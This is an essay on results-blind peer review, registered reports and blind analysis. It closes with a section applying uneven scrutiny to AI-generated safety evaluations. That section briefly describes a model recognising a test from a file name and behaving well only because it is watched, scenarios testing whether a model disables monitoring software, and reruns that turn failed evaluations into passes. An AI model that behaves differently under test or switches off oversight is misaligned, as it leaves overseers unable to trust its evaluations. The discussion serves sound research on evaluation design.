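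Reviewers also penalise studies for weaknesses they don't have. In *The Null Result Penalty* (2024), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues found that economists considered null results less precisely estimated than large, significant ones, even when the precision was the same. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students.

The bias may be smaller elsewhere. Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes an experiment in which 127 reviewers for a psychology conference rated a dummy abstract about one point higher out of ten when its result was significant. These reviewers may have been unusually alert to the problem, since the conference's organisers were keen on reform.

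Reviewers do not necessarily want a positive result, and Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, came closer to testing whether they favour the results they do want. Referees for a behaviourist journal rated the same methods at 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the results supported behaviourism, 2.4 when the results contradicted it and 3.4 when the paper contained no results. An accidental misprint made the procedure impossible, and 25% of the referees who saw supportive results noticed it, compared with 71% of those who saw contradictory results and 36% of those who saw none. These figures are rough because each group had only about 13 referees.

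### The steps of a registered report

Suppose that researchers wanted to run the antibiotics trial for real, as a registered report. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, describe a process that would go like this:

1. The researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses. They state how many patients they need, what counts as an infection and what they will conclude if the two groups do equally well.
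2. Reviewers judge this plan and ask for changes. If the sample is too small, the researchers can still enlarge it.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal gives in-principle acceptance. It promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence.
4. The researchers usually deposit the approved plan in a public archive, sometimes under a temporary embargo, and run the study.
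5. They submit the full paper for a second review. Reviewers check whether the researchers kept to the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but they do not reopen the question or the methods.

Without the restriction in the last step, a reviewer who disliked the result could decide at the second review that the sample had been too small.

Because of the same restriction, some real flaws will get through. A reviewer who notices one late can point it out, but the researchers usually just discuss it in the paper. Journals make rare exceptions when the editor, authors and reviewers all agree that the error is severe. The first review therefore matters a great deal, and Emerson's reviewers missed most of the errors in what they read.

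Journals do not have to publish a badly conducted study. The plan can include quality checks that are independent of the main result, such as confirming that patients took the antibiotics, and a journal can reject a paper that fails them. Such rejections are rare. When Chambers and Tzavella wrote, no paper had failed the second review at the three journals where Chambers handled registered reports. Researchers may add analyses that they thought of later if they label them as such.

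Readers can check whether researchers followed their plan only if they can read the plan. In 2018, half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted registered reports did not require authors to make the plan public. By 2022, 87% of the 213 journals with published policies required this.

### From parapsychology to mainstream journals

The idea is much older than the name. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested that journals should judge research only by its procedures, so that referees could not call a sound study inconclusive once they saw its results. Mainstream journals did not adopt this, but a journal of parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, soon tried something similar.

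*Registered reports* (Wiseman et al., 2019) describes an early version of the format in parapsychology, a field then under attack for weak methods and for hiding failed experiments. In a 1974 lecture, Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, proposed that experimenters write their papers before collecting data and start the experiment only after an editor had promised to publish whatever they found. Johnson and a colleague, Sybo Schouten, then founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which invited authors to submit their designs in advance from 1976 and published such papers alongside ordinary ones until 1993.

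The procedure was looser than today's. Reviewers saw the paper only once, before the experiment, and the journal apparently did not keep the plans, so nobody can check how closely researchers followed them.

In medicine, by contrast, a 1997 US law required researchers to register clinical trials, and by 2005 leading medical journals would not publish unregistered ones. But registering a trial did not guarantee its publication. Registered reports, which combine advance review with guaranteed publication, reached mainstream science in 2013, when *Cortex* and two psychology journals began to offer them. By 2022, nearly 300 journals offered them.

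### Reviewing a study that is already finished

Journals can also hide the results of a completed study from reviewers at first. BMC Psychology, which offered this option from 2016 to 2020, reviewed papers in two stages. Reviewers first read the paper without its results or any discussion of them. If the journal accepted it at that stage, reviewers then read the whole paper and checked that the results and conclusions did not stray from the question and methods without good reason. At least 13 journals had some version of this option by 2022.

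When results-blind review is used for a finished study, researchers don't have to wait months for approval before they start, which matters to a student with one year to finish a project. But the review comes too late to improve the study, and the authors already know how it turned out.

That knowledge can shape the methods section. Suppose researchers measure five unrelated outcomes of a treatment that does nothing. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If one does, they can write the paper as if they had always meant to measure only that outcome. A reviewer who cannot see the results will read a focused plan and may well approve it.

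Ben Ansell and David Samuels, who edited *Comparative Political Studies* when it tried the format, raised this objection on The Monkey Cage, a political science blog. They argued that the gains vanish if authors rewrite their designs to suit their findings, and reported that some reviewers refused to believe the submissions were free of results. Discover's *A New Kind of Peer Review?* partly answers the objection by arguing that authors have less reason to fish for a positive result if good methods alone will get them published. That would help only with authors who know, while analysing the data, that they will submit to such a journal.

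Overcoming Bias' *Conclusion-Blind Review* suggests a more unusual approach, in which authors would submit two versions of each paper with opposite conclusions and say which was real only after the journal had accepted it. Reviewers would in effect have to consider the opposite, because they would read both versions. Unlike ordinary results-blind review, this would also let them examine how the authors present and interpret results. However, authors would have to invent convincing false results, and reviewers might be able to tell which results were real.

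### Blind analysis

The same post describes how the physicist Riley Newman measured the strength of gravity at short distances. Such measurements are delicate, and researchers can be tempted to keep hunting for mistakes until their answer matches the accepted one. Newman therefore gave a colleague the exact value of one key quantity and worked with a version that had random noise added. He asked for the true value only after removing every error he could find, and he published whatever number came out.

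In a blind analysis, analysts make their choices using masked data. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, explain how this works in the social sciences. A data manager alters the data to remove the effect of interest, often by shuffling the outcomes among participants. An analyst uses the altered data to write and test the whole analysis, registers it, and then runs it on the real data.

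Suppose that in the antibiotics trial, 30 of 500 patients on the short course developed infections, compared with 10 of 500 on the long one. Shuffling would leave the total at 40 but put roughly 20 infections in each group. The analyst could see how many records were incomplete and decide what to do about patients who had missed doses, without knowing which treatment each decision would favour.

Masking matters because researchers check their own work unevenly too. They tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them and stop when it pleases them, which Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen call biased debugging. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, a paper on research into the nerve disease ALS, reports a small test of masking. An experimenter measured a type of nerve connection in healthy and affected mice without knowing which were which, and found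 no significant difference. When the same person knew, the connections looked about 20% smaller in the affected mice. That analysis included some additional tissue, so masking may not explain the whole difference.

Blind analysts can also revise an analysis without being influenced by the results, which is harder with a fixed plan. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a study that a journal had accepted in advance, the analyst found an inconsistency in the approved plan and corrected it while the data were still masked. The researchers also fixed a typing error in the code that was found only after the unmasking. They argued that this correction was unambiguous, but a less obvious one at that point would have raised the suspicion that the results had influenced it.

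Critics can also work with masked data. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen repeated three published experiments, and the original authors raised many of their concerns about data quality and code only after seeing the outcome. By then neither side could weigh the objections impartially. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen suggest sending the original authors the masked data and the finished code before revealing the outcome. They demonstrate how to mask the data from all three experiments, but have not tested whether sharing masked data prevents disputes.

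### Which decisions are protected?

Each procedure keeps the results away from different people at different times.

| Procedure | Researchers' analysis | Reviewers' scrutiny of the methods | Decision to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration without review | Partly protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Registered report | Protected where the plan is specific | Protected at the first review | Protected by in-principle acceptance |
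| Results-blind review of a finished study | Not protected | Protected at the first review | Largely protected by provisional acceptance |
| Blind analysis | Protected until the unmasking | Protected only if reviewers also see masked data first | Not protected |

Preregistration alone is the weakest of these remedies. A dated plan makes it harder to change a hypothesis unnoticed, but only if the plan is detailed and somebody compares it with the paper. Ansell and Samuels point out that researchers could preregister several designs and submit only the one that worked. Reviewers also still see the results, which can make them more lenient or harsher.

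Combining a registered report with a blind analysis closes some of these gaps, because it guarantees publication and lets researchers deal with surprises in the data without seeing the results.

### Zero by design

Reviewers cannot react to a result they cannot see, so the asymmetry score at that stage is zero, even for reviewers who are stubborn or have a reputation to defend. An experiment to confirm this would be pointless, because both groups of reviewers would read the same pages.

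With a finished study, however, reviewers may guess the result, perhaps because they have heard the authors give a talk. Suppose that they guess correctly with probability *p* and then rate the methods as if they knew. A correct guess produces the usual gap and a wrong one reverses it, so that

*remaining asymmetry score = (2p − 1) × usual asymmetry score*

If reviewers guess the hidden result at random (*p* = 0.5), none of the gap remains. If Emerson's reviewers had guessed correctly three times out of four, half of their 0.71-point gap would have remained. This cannot happen at the first review of a registered report, because there is no result yet to find out.

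Reviewers can still be biased against a question. Someone who fears what a study will find may reject the plan, and the asymmetry score will not measure this bias because the rating doesn't depend on the result. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post foresaw this problem for parapsychology, where reviewers might judge the topic instead of the conclusion.

Studies need to test whether uneven scrutiny returns once reviewers see the results, and how much reviewers miss without them. The second review leaves room for judgment. If the antibiotics researchers had to replace a hospital that dropped out, reviewers might call this a sensible adjustment if they liked the result and a breach of the plan if they didn't.

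Results also help reviewers find honest mistakes. The misprint in Mahoney's paper gave the number of children as eight, which was impossible because the researchers had supposedly divided them into groups of three. Referees who saw the results also had a table with data for twelve children, a second clue that was unavailable to those who reviewed only the methods.

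## What happens when journals review studies without seeing the results?

A results-blind first review has an asymmetry score of zero by design. Researchers studying these formats in practice have mostly counted how many null results are published. That is easier to measure than fairness, but a journal can publish more null results without its reviewers becoming fairer.

### More null results in print

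Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. They looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

Unbiased reporting seems unlikely to produce a figure as high as 96%. Many journals require registered reports to have 90% power, which means a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, studies with that much power would have supported only about 90% of them. So some null results probably went unpublished, or researchers adjusted their analyses or hypotheses until the two agreed. By contrast, unbiased studies with 90% power would, on average, produce the 44% figure if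 46% of the hypotheses were true and 5% of tests of false ones came out positive by chance.

However, the format's effect on bias may not explain the whole 52-point gap. Scheel and colleagues themselves call a reduction in publication bias and false positives only "a plausible factor". Chambers and Tzavella, prominent supporters of registered reports, offer two other explanations. Authors may use the format to test riskier hypotheses because they know the journal will publish their paper whatever the results. The format may also attract authors who already take care to avoid bias. Suppose that the ordinary papers tested safer hypotheses, 70% of which would have been supported under unbiased reporting. Bias would then explain 26 points of the gap, and the choice of hypotheses would explain the other 26.

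Replications could also lower the figure for registered reports, because researchers often replicate findings they doubt. According to Chambers and Tzavella, only about half of the hypotheses in registered reports come from original studies. But replications are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If half of the 71 reports had been replications that all failed, and the original studies had succeeded at the usual rate of 96%, the overall figure would have been 48%, still above 44%.

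In a larger comparison, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and again found that registered reports supported fewer of their hypotheses. O'Mahony also checked a small sample for hypotheses that authors had made up after seeing the results, and found some evidence of this in 12 ordinary papers and none in 12 registered reports. Matching makes the two sets of papers more alike, but it can't show how risky the authors thought their hypotheses were, and O'Mahony leaves open what caused the difference.

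Evidence on preregistration makes it less likely that the gap is due to careful authors. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, found only one study that examined preregistered papers separately from registered reports. In that study, the share of positive results in preregistered papers was within one percentage point of the share in papers without preregistration. People who preregister presumably also want to avoid bias, so if careful authors were the main reason for the gap, preregistered papers should have had fewer positive results too. Advance review and the promise of publication seem to have an effect that preregistration alone does not.

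### Are registered reports better studies?

A null result is worth more if the study behind it is sound. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues therefore asked 353 researchers to judge the quality of registered reports and ordinary papers. The Center for Open Science describes their method in *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). The Center is a non-profit that promotes registered reports, and one of the study's leaders works there.

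The researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers. Half of the ordinary papers had the same lead author as a registered report, and the other half covered a similar topic in the same journal at around the same time. Each reviewer judged one registered report and one matching paper, in random order.

For each paper, reviewers first read the introduction, the preliminary evidence and the methods of the last study. They rated these on eight criteria, including the rigour of the methods and the importance of the question. Then they read the results and discussion and gave seven more ratings. Finally, they read the title and abstract and gave four more, including one for the paper's overall quality.

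Registered reports had higher average ratings than ordinary papers on all 19 criteria. They rated substantially higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis and for overall quality. They rated only slightly higher for the novelty of the question, and the uncertainty there was large enough that ordinary papers might have been a little better.

Reviewers rated the methods before reading the results, so their opinion of the results could not influence those ratings unless they already knew the paper. But Chambers and Tzavella describe the papers as only "partially-blinded", so some reviewers may have realised which one was the registered report. Enthusiasm for the format can't fully explain why registered reports did better, because they also did better among reviewers who were neutral or sceptical about the format.

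Registered reports still received higher ratings after reviewers had read the results. If more than half of these reports had null results, as in Scheel's sample, any prejudice against null results should have lowered those ratings. Perhaps better methods offset this effect. Researchers could test for asymmetric scrutiny almost directly by having reviewers rate the same methods before and after seeing the results, and checking whether the ratings fall more when the result is null.

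Tim Errington, one of the study's leaders, points out that nobody randomly assigned the studies to a format. Comparing papers by the same lead author helps guard against the possibility that better researchers choose registered reports, but the same person may still save their best-planned project for the format. Two of Soderberg's co-authors suggest that the format itself could improve quality because reviewers without results must concentrate on the question and the methods, and because they can get a flaw fixed before the study begins. Fixing flaws early would produce better papers even if reviewers had never been biased.

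### Hiding the results of finished studies

BMC Psychology, the journal that offered results-blind review of completed work, planned to test it in a randomised trial. *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*, by Button, Clark and colleagues, reports on the first step, a feasibility study that began in December 2016. Authors could choose to have their papers reviewed without the results, and there was no control group.

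Of the first 50 research articles submitted, 14 entered the study. The journal had made first decisions on six of these, accepting two in principle, asking for revisions to three, and rejecting one with an invitation to resubmit. It had made final decisions on two and accepted one of them. First decisions took 46 days on average, compared with 82 days for the journal's ordinary submissions.

These figures show that the procedure is workable, but six decisions are too few to show that it is faster. Authors who volunteer may also have papers that are easier to review. The team planned to compare the shares of positive, unclear and null findings in accepted articles, and to assess the quality of the articles' methods. No results from a full trial appear to have been published.

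*Comparative Political Studies* tried results-blind review in a special issue. In Retraction Watch's *We’re blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?*, guest editor Mike Findley explains that authors could submit either a plan for a study or a finished paper without its results. One author withdrew, and the editors rejected eight submissions without review and sent ten to reviewers. Of those ten, the journal accepted two plans and one finished study.

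One of the three studies tested whether images of the ruler in the United Arab Emirates make people more obedient or more supportive of the regime, and found no meaningful evidence of either effect. Its authors told The Monkey Cage they were relieved to have a guaranteed publication, especially as junior academics. A second study, on how people react to bombings and other forms of protest, had mixed results. The third found that auditors in Brazil were more lenient towards politicians when politicians had appointed them with few constraints.

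The reviewers still cared about results. Marginal Revolution's *Results Free Review* quotes the guest editors, who wrote that reviewers "appeared reluctant to endorse manuscripts in which null findings were possible". Reviewers and authors found it hard to accept that a null result might mean a theory was wrong, and suspected a weak test instead. Some reviewers were troubled to realise how much they normally relied on strong findings.

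The asymmetry score can't detect this reluctance, but the reluctance can still keep null results out of print if reviewers approve only studies they expect to succeed. The guest editors think studies of questions far from existing research may also have difficulty getting approved, because reviewers will support a study only if they believe a null result would be interesting.

That demand is partly reasonable. A study is more useful if people would learn something from either outcome, and a journal can't publish everything. One of the reviewers, Matt Winters, told The Monkey Cage that not having the results made him ask what he would learn if they didn't support the hypothesis. He was in effect considering the opposite without being told to. The question becomes unfair when a reviewer would accept a positive result as proof of the theory but dismiss a null result from the same design as a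 failure of the method.

The special issue has three published papers and no comparison group, so it can't show how often this happens. It does suggest that journals should tell reviewers how to handle possible null results, for instance by asking whether the study is large enough for a null result to count against the theory. Chambers and Tzavella advise reviewers to check whether the planned analysis can provide evidence that an effect is absent, because a nonsignificant result from an ordinary significance test does not.

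### The randomised trial

Randomly assigning studies to a publishing format would separate the effect of registered reports from the choices of the authors who use them. Brian Nosek and colleagues at the Center for Open Science proposed such a trial in *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (2022). HigherGov's record of the resulting grant, *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format*, lists $750,000 from the US National Science Foundation for work between September 2022 and August 2026.

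The grant has supported two projects. The Center for Open Science's *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* describes the first, which uses a survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries on what makes a good life. Researchers who want early access to the data normally have to submit either a preregistration or the first stage of a registered report. Those who join the trial agree to be randomly assigned to one of the two.

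The trial avoids the problem of authors choosing the format, but its control group preregisters its studies, so it can't compare registered reports with ordinary papers. Researchers can also abandon the registered report if it doesn't work out. The trial mainly measures their experiences and how long their projects take.

The second project, described in the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, tests a smaller change. Reviewers often ask authors for new data or analyses, and authors may then feel pressure to produce results that the reviewers will like. Authors in the test group instead submit a plan for the extra work. If the journal approves the plan, it accepts the paper in principle before the authors do the work. In a pilot with seven journals, the team had randomised 24 manuscripts by the end of May 2025, and five had received a final decision. The project is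 now recruiting more journals.

The project's main outcome is the time from submission to final decision, and the team also records how often papers report null results. Its reviewers have already seen the original findings, so the procedure can protect only their judgment of the additional work.

Neither project appears to have published its main results by December 2026, which is unsurprising. Haber, Errington and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of a precommitment policy applied during peer review*, say experiments on journal policy are difficult because they need large samples and complicated logistics, and because journals tend to prefer what they already do.

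Researchers have done more experiments on other parts of peer review. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviews 52 published studies that changed peer review at working journals, conferences and funding agencies. The review has sections on hiding authors' identities, training reviewers and giving them incentives, but none on hiding results. Boudreau concludes that many interventions change what reviewers and authors do without much affecting reviewers' judgments. However, judgments do depend on who the reviewers are and what information stands out, so there is some reason to expect that removing the results would matter.

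*Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of research in psychology, likewise describes the evidence as limited but promising. It calls in particular for research on how reviewers handle registered reports, because the benefits may depend on how well reviewers do this.

### Delay and exploratory research

Approval usually takes several months, which can be too long for a researcher with a short contract or a grant that requires work to start immediately. In medicine, a journal and an ethics committee may each insist on approving the exact plan, so if one requires a change, the researchers must go back to the other for approval.

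Supporters reply that authors can save time later, because they don't have to submit a finished paper to one journal after another until somebody likes the results. Journals can also shorten the wait. Chambers and Tzavella suggest that authors first send a short outline, and that editors then book reviewers for a fixed date about six weeks later while the authors write the full plan. For research on COVID-19, *Royal Society Open Science* recruited nearly 900 scientists willing to review plans within 24 to 48 hours of accepting a request, though few subjects would attract that many volunteers.

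The delay doesn't seem to keep junior researchers away. At *Cortex*, doctoral students and other early-career researchers led 78% of submitted registered reports, compared with 67% of a sample of ordinary articles. But the figures leave out researchers who didn't submit because they couldn't wait. The trial with the survey data should help to settle whether the format saves time overall.

The format's poor fit with exploratory research is harder to fix, because researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for can't say in advance how they will test it. Nearly all the designs that *Comparative Political Studies* received were experiments or close to it. The guest editors feared that social science would become more uniform if every journal required results-free review. They want this kind of review to be one option among several, and Chambers and Tzavella agree that the format isn't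 meant for purely exploratory work.

Even researchers with a clear hypothesis can find it hard to plan everything in advance. *No System Is Perfect*, a study of a journal process similar to registered reports, found that authors struggled to plan in as much detail as the process required. The researchers who studied the ruler's image felt that early acceptance kept them from making improvements they thought of later. Clearer rules on changes would help. For example, a journal could let authors submit an amendment for approval before they see any results, which would preserve the protection against bias.

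Reviewers in *No System Is Perfect* also missed being able to see which analyses had "worked". Ben Ansell and David Samuels, the regular editors of *Comparative Political Studies*, similarly noted that reviewers often find problems by asking authors to explain or extend an analysis, which they can't do without data. They also argued that some research is valuable because its results overturn what people believed, and concluded that the journal was unlikely to repeat the experiment.

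Results can reveal a coding error that nobody would have found in the plan. But reviewers who use the results to decide which analysis was sensible risk approving whichever one gave the answer they expected. A second review, after the journal has committed to publishing the study, lets them check the data for errors while avoiding that risk.

### Departures from the plan and the second review

Results-blind approval of a plan offers little protection if the researchers then do something else. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Peter Clayson and colleagues found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports that used EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain. Of these, 92 had led to published papers. Only 15 of the papers fully kept to their plans. On average, the papers matched their plans on 60% of the details that the team checked, such as sample size, rules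 for excluding data and statistical methods.

These figures combine registered reports with unreviewed preregistrations, so they can't show how well registered reports do. Clayson thinks busy researchers don't bother to report small changes that seem harmless, and he doesn't suspect fraud. But he adds that nobody knows how much such changes affect the results. His own study was a registered report, and the paper describes how the team departed from its plan.

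Reviewers may also notice a departure from the plan only when they dislike the result. The second review of a registered report should prevent this, but only if reviewers check the paper against the plan line by line.

The second review also lets reviewers reopen methods they have already approved. A survey by Registered Reports Community Feedback, *PCI RR (Peer Community In Registered Reports)*, provides a little evidence on how often this happens. PCI RR reviews registered reports independently of journals, and 13 of its authors answered questions about the second review.

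| What authors said about the second review | Not at all | To a minor extent | To a major extent | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers or the editor re-evaluated parts that they had already approved | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Reviewers or the editor pressed for inappropriate changes to approved parts | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the ten authors who gave an opinion on the first question thought the reviewers or editor had gone back over approved parts, though usually only a little. On a separate question, one of the 13 said the main results had a minor influence on the evaluation. Another five said results had been used in the evaluation only to confirm that quality checks had succeeded.

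This is reassuring about serious abuses at one service. But all 13 authors were recalling reviews that ended in acceptance, and PCI RR specialises in the format, so its reviewers probably know the rules better than most. Authors also can't tell whether a reviewer who raised an old objection would have done so if the results had been different.

### Have reviewers become fairer?

The large difference in published results does not by itself show that reviewers were the problem. Suppose that authors submit every completed study, that 44% of these studies support their hypotheses, and that reviewers are as biased as those in Emerson's trial, who recommended 97.3% of positive papers and 80.0% of papers that found no difference. If journals follow one reviewer's recommendation, the share of positive results rises from 44% to 49%. If they require two independent reviewers to agree, it rises to 54%,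 which is still far below 96%.

Reviewers and editors in psychology may be much more biased than Emerson's, but more likely, much of the excess of positive results arises before review, when researchers leave null results unpublished or keep analysing the data until they find an effect. Researchers may do this because they expect reviewers to reject null results, so biased review could still be the underlying cause. But in that case, registered reports could produce many more null results mainly by changing what authors do.

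The evidence also concerns positive and null results, whereas asymmetric scrutiny concerns welcome and unwelcome ones. A drug's critics may welcome a null result, and a reviewer may dislike a positive finding that threatens their own theory. Mahoney's small experiment with behaviourist referees is still closer to the question, because it varied whether the results suited the referees.

So the case that results-blind review makes scrutiny fairer still rests mainly on logic. That logic is very strong for the first review, provided that reviewers can't guess the results. Journals that publish registered reports could collect better evidence about the second review, when reviewers see the results, without a new trial. When reviewers approve a plan, before anyone knows how the study will turn out, journals could ask them which result they hope for. Journals could later count how many new objections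 to the approved methods these reviewers raise after welcome and unwelcome results. If reviewers raised more objections to equally good plans after unwelcome results, uneven scrutiny would have returned at the second review.

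## Where can uneven scrutiny enter the review of AI-generated safety evaluations?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous ability or tendency, such as helping people build weapons or lying to users. AI laboratories use the results to decide how to train a model and whether to release it. In an AI-generated safety evaluation, an AI system designs the test, runs it or writes up the results, and people then review some or all of that work.

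Reviewers of AI-generated safety evaluations are in a similar position to journal reviewers, but they often work for the company that wants to release the model. An alarming result can mean retraining or a delay, so the pressure before a release mostly favours reassuring results. But a researcher who studies deception may be pleased to find a striking case of it, and may then accept an alarming result too easily.

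### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing figures on how much of its research AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains the approach. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did not operate fully autonomously on any of it.

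The 26% covers all of Anthropic's AI research, not just safety. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all research and 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out itself. So AI's share of the computing power was about twice as high for safety research as for research overall. These figures don't show who made the important judgments or how much of the work consisted of evaluations.

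AI development is also getting faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). If new models arrive faster and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers will have less time for each evaluation.

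For some safety problems, AI agents can already do most of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models. These included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also reduced the misbehaviour on a test the agents had never seen.

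Experienced researchers had proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the researchers' best on each. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could refine their methods. Their score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised it.

The agents were repairing models and did not design the tests used to judge whether a repair had worked. If a test is faulty, agents may spend days improving a score that has little to do with safety.

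### From design to release decision

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new model will switch off monitoring software that gets in its way. An AI agent writes several hundred scenarios in which the model could do so, runs them, scores the transcripts and drafts a report. People review the report, and managers consider it alongside other evaluations when they decide whether to release the model. The table shows how the same evaluation could be treated differently depending on its result.

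| Stage | If the result is reassuring | If the result is alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the scenarios | Nobody asks whether the model recognised the test | Reviewers object that the scenarios are unrealistic |
| Running the test | The first run stands | The team looks for bugs and runs the test again |
| Scoring the transcripts | Reviewers accept the scores | Reviewers reread the transcripts marked unsafe and reclassify some |
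| Interpreting the score | Reviewers conclude that the model is trustworthy | Reviewers suggest that the model misunderstood its instructions |
| Writing the report | The result goes in the summary | The result comes with a long list of caveats |
| Deciding on release | Managers count it as evidence of safety | Managers ask for another evaluation |

Every reaction to the alarming result could be good practice, because some scenarios are unrealistic and some alarming scores come from bugs. But similar faults can also produce a reassuring score, and then nobody looks for them.

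AI agents can make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" when testing whether a model secretly pursues its own goals. A model that sees the name may detect the test and behave well. The result would be reassuring, so the reviewers would have little reason to check the file names.

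Rerunning only the evaluations with alarming results can also turn a failure into a pass. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing an evaluation by luck. If the team reruns each failure up to twice and accepts the first pass, the model's chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the team always ran the test three times and took the majority result, the chance would be about 10%. Repeating a test is a good idea as long as the decision to stop doesn't depend on the results.

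The table shows where uneven scrutiny could occur, not where any laboratory is known to have applied it. Evidence from other fields gives reason to expect it. In Emerson's trial, for instance, journal reviewers found twice as many errors in a paper when its result was null. Direct evidence would require comparing how often a laboratory's staff rerun, debug or reinterpret reassuring evaluations and alarming ones of similar quality.

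### What uneven checking does to 100 evaluations

A hypothetical laboratory has 100 evaluations, 50 that look reassuring and 50 that look alarming. In each group, 10 have a fault that reversed the conclusion. One team of reviewers dislikes alarming results and catches 8 of the 10 faults behind false alarms but only 3 of the 10 behind false reassurances. The table compares this team with one that checks both groups equally closely and one that checks reassuring results more closely. All three teams catch 11 faults on average, and they correct the conclusion whenever they catch one.

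| Reviewers check harder | False reassurances left | False alarms left | Evaluations that look reassuring after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming results | 7 | 2 | 55 |
| Neither | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50 |
| Reassuring results | 2 | 7 | 45 |

Nine wrong conclusions remain in every case, so a laboratory that counted only total errors would not notice that uneven checking changes which errors are left. Uneven checking also makes the model look safer overall, because 55 evaluations look reassuring when only 50 should.

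Whether this matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm may delay a harmless model, whereas a false reassurance may let a dangerous one out. If a false reassurance does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the errors left by the reviewers who check alarming results harder do 72 units of harm, compared with 49.5 for equal checking and 27 for checking reassuring results harder. A laboratory may therefore be better off with reviewers who give reassuring results extra scrutiny than with even-handed ones, although too many false alarms might teach staff to ignore real ones.

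The example assumes that faults are equally common in both groups. When they aren't, uneven checking can be efficient. Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and an AI judge mislabels 10% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. It will mark 180 transcripts as unsafe, 90 of them wrongly, and miss 10 unsafe ones. A reviewer who rereads the 180 will find on average one mistake in every two transcripts, compared with one in every 82 among the other 820.

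Starting with the 180 makes sense, but a reviewer who checks only those will report that the model behaved unsafely 9% of the time instead of the true 10%, and every remaining mistake makes the model look safer than it is.

### Scoring choices that change the finding

Reviewers who dislike a result can often find a reasonable argument for measuring it differently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much difference this can make. The main experiment scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The models answered either directly or through a scaffold, software that organises a model's work, for example by splitting a question into parts.

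In a smaller experiment, five models answered the same questions with and without a list of possible answers. This changed the safety scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On the sycophancy questions it even changed which model came first:

| Model | Answers that resisted sycophancy, multiple choice | Answers that resisted sycophancy, free response |
|---|---|---|
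| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the free responses, so some of the difference in the models' scores may come from the scoring method rather than their behavior. But either format would look reasonable in a report, and a team that chose one after seeing both sets of scores could make either model look better.

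The scoring method matters too. One simple way to detect whether a model has refused a harmful request is to search its answer for certain keywords. Gringras used an AI judge instead, and calculated that a keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. It would have counted some agents' long-winded reasoning as partial compliance with the request.

Even the direction of an effect can depend on the analysis. In one scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer. In the main analysis, this lowered measured safety by 0.8 points. But when Gringras analysed the data from five of the models in 384 ways, about three-quarters of the analyses showed a significant improvement.

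An alarming result sometimes deserves the extra checking it gets. A scaffold that split questions among several copies of the model reduced measured safety by 7.3 points. The drop was partly an artefact of the test, because most of the copies never saw the multiple-choice options. Restoring the options on two of the benchmarks recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

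However, the same scaffold made Llama 4 look 18.8 points less sycophantic. The check with restored options did not include the sycophancy questions, so it can't show whether this welcome change was also an artefact.

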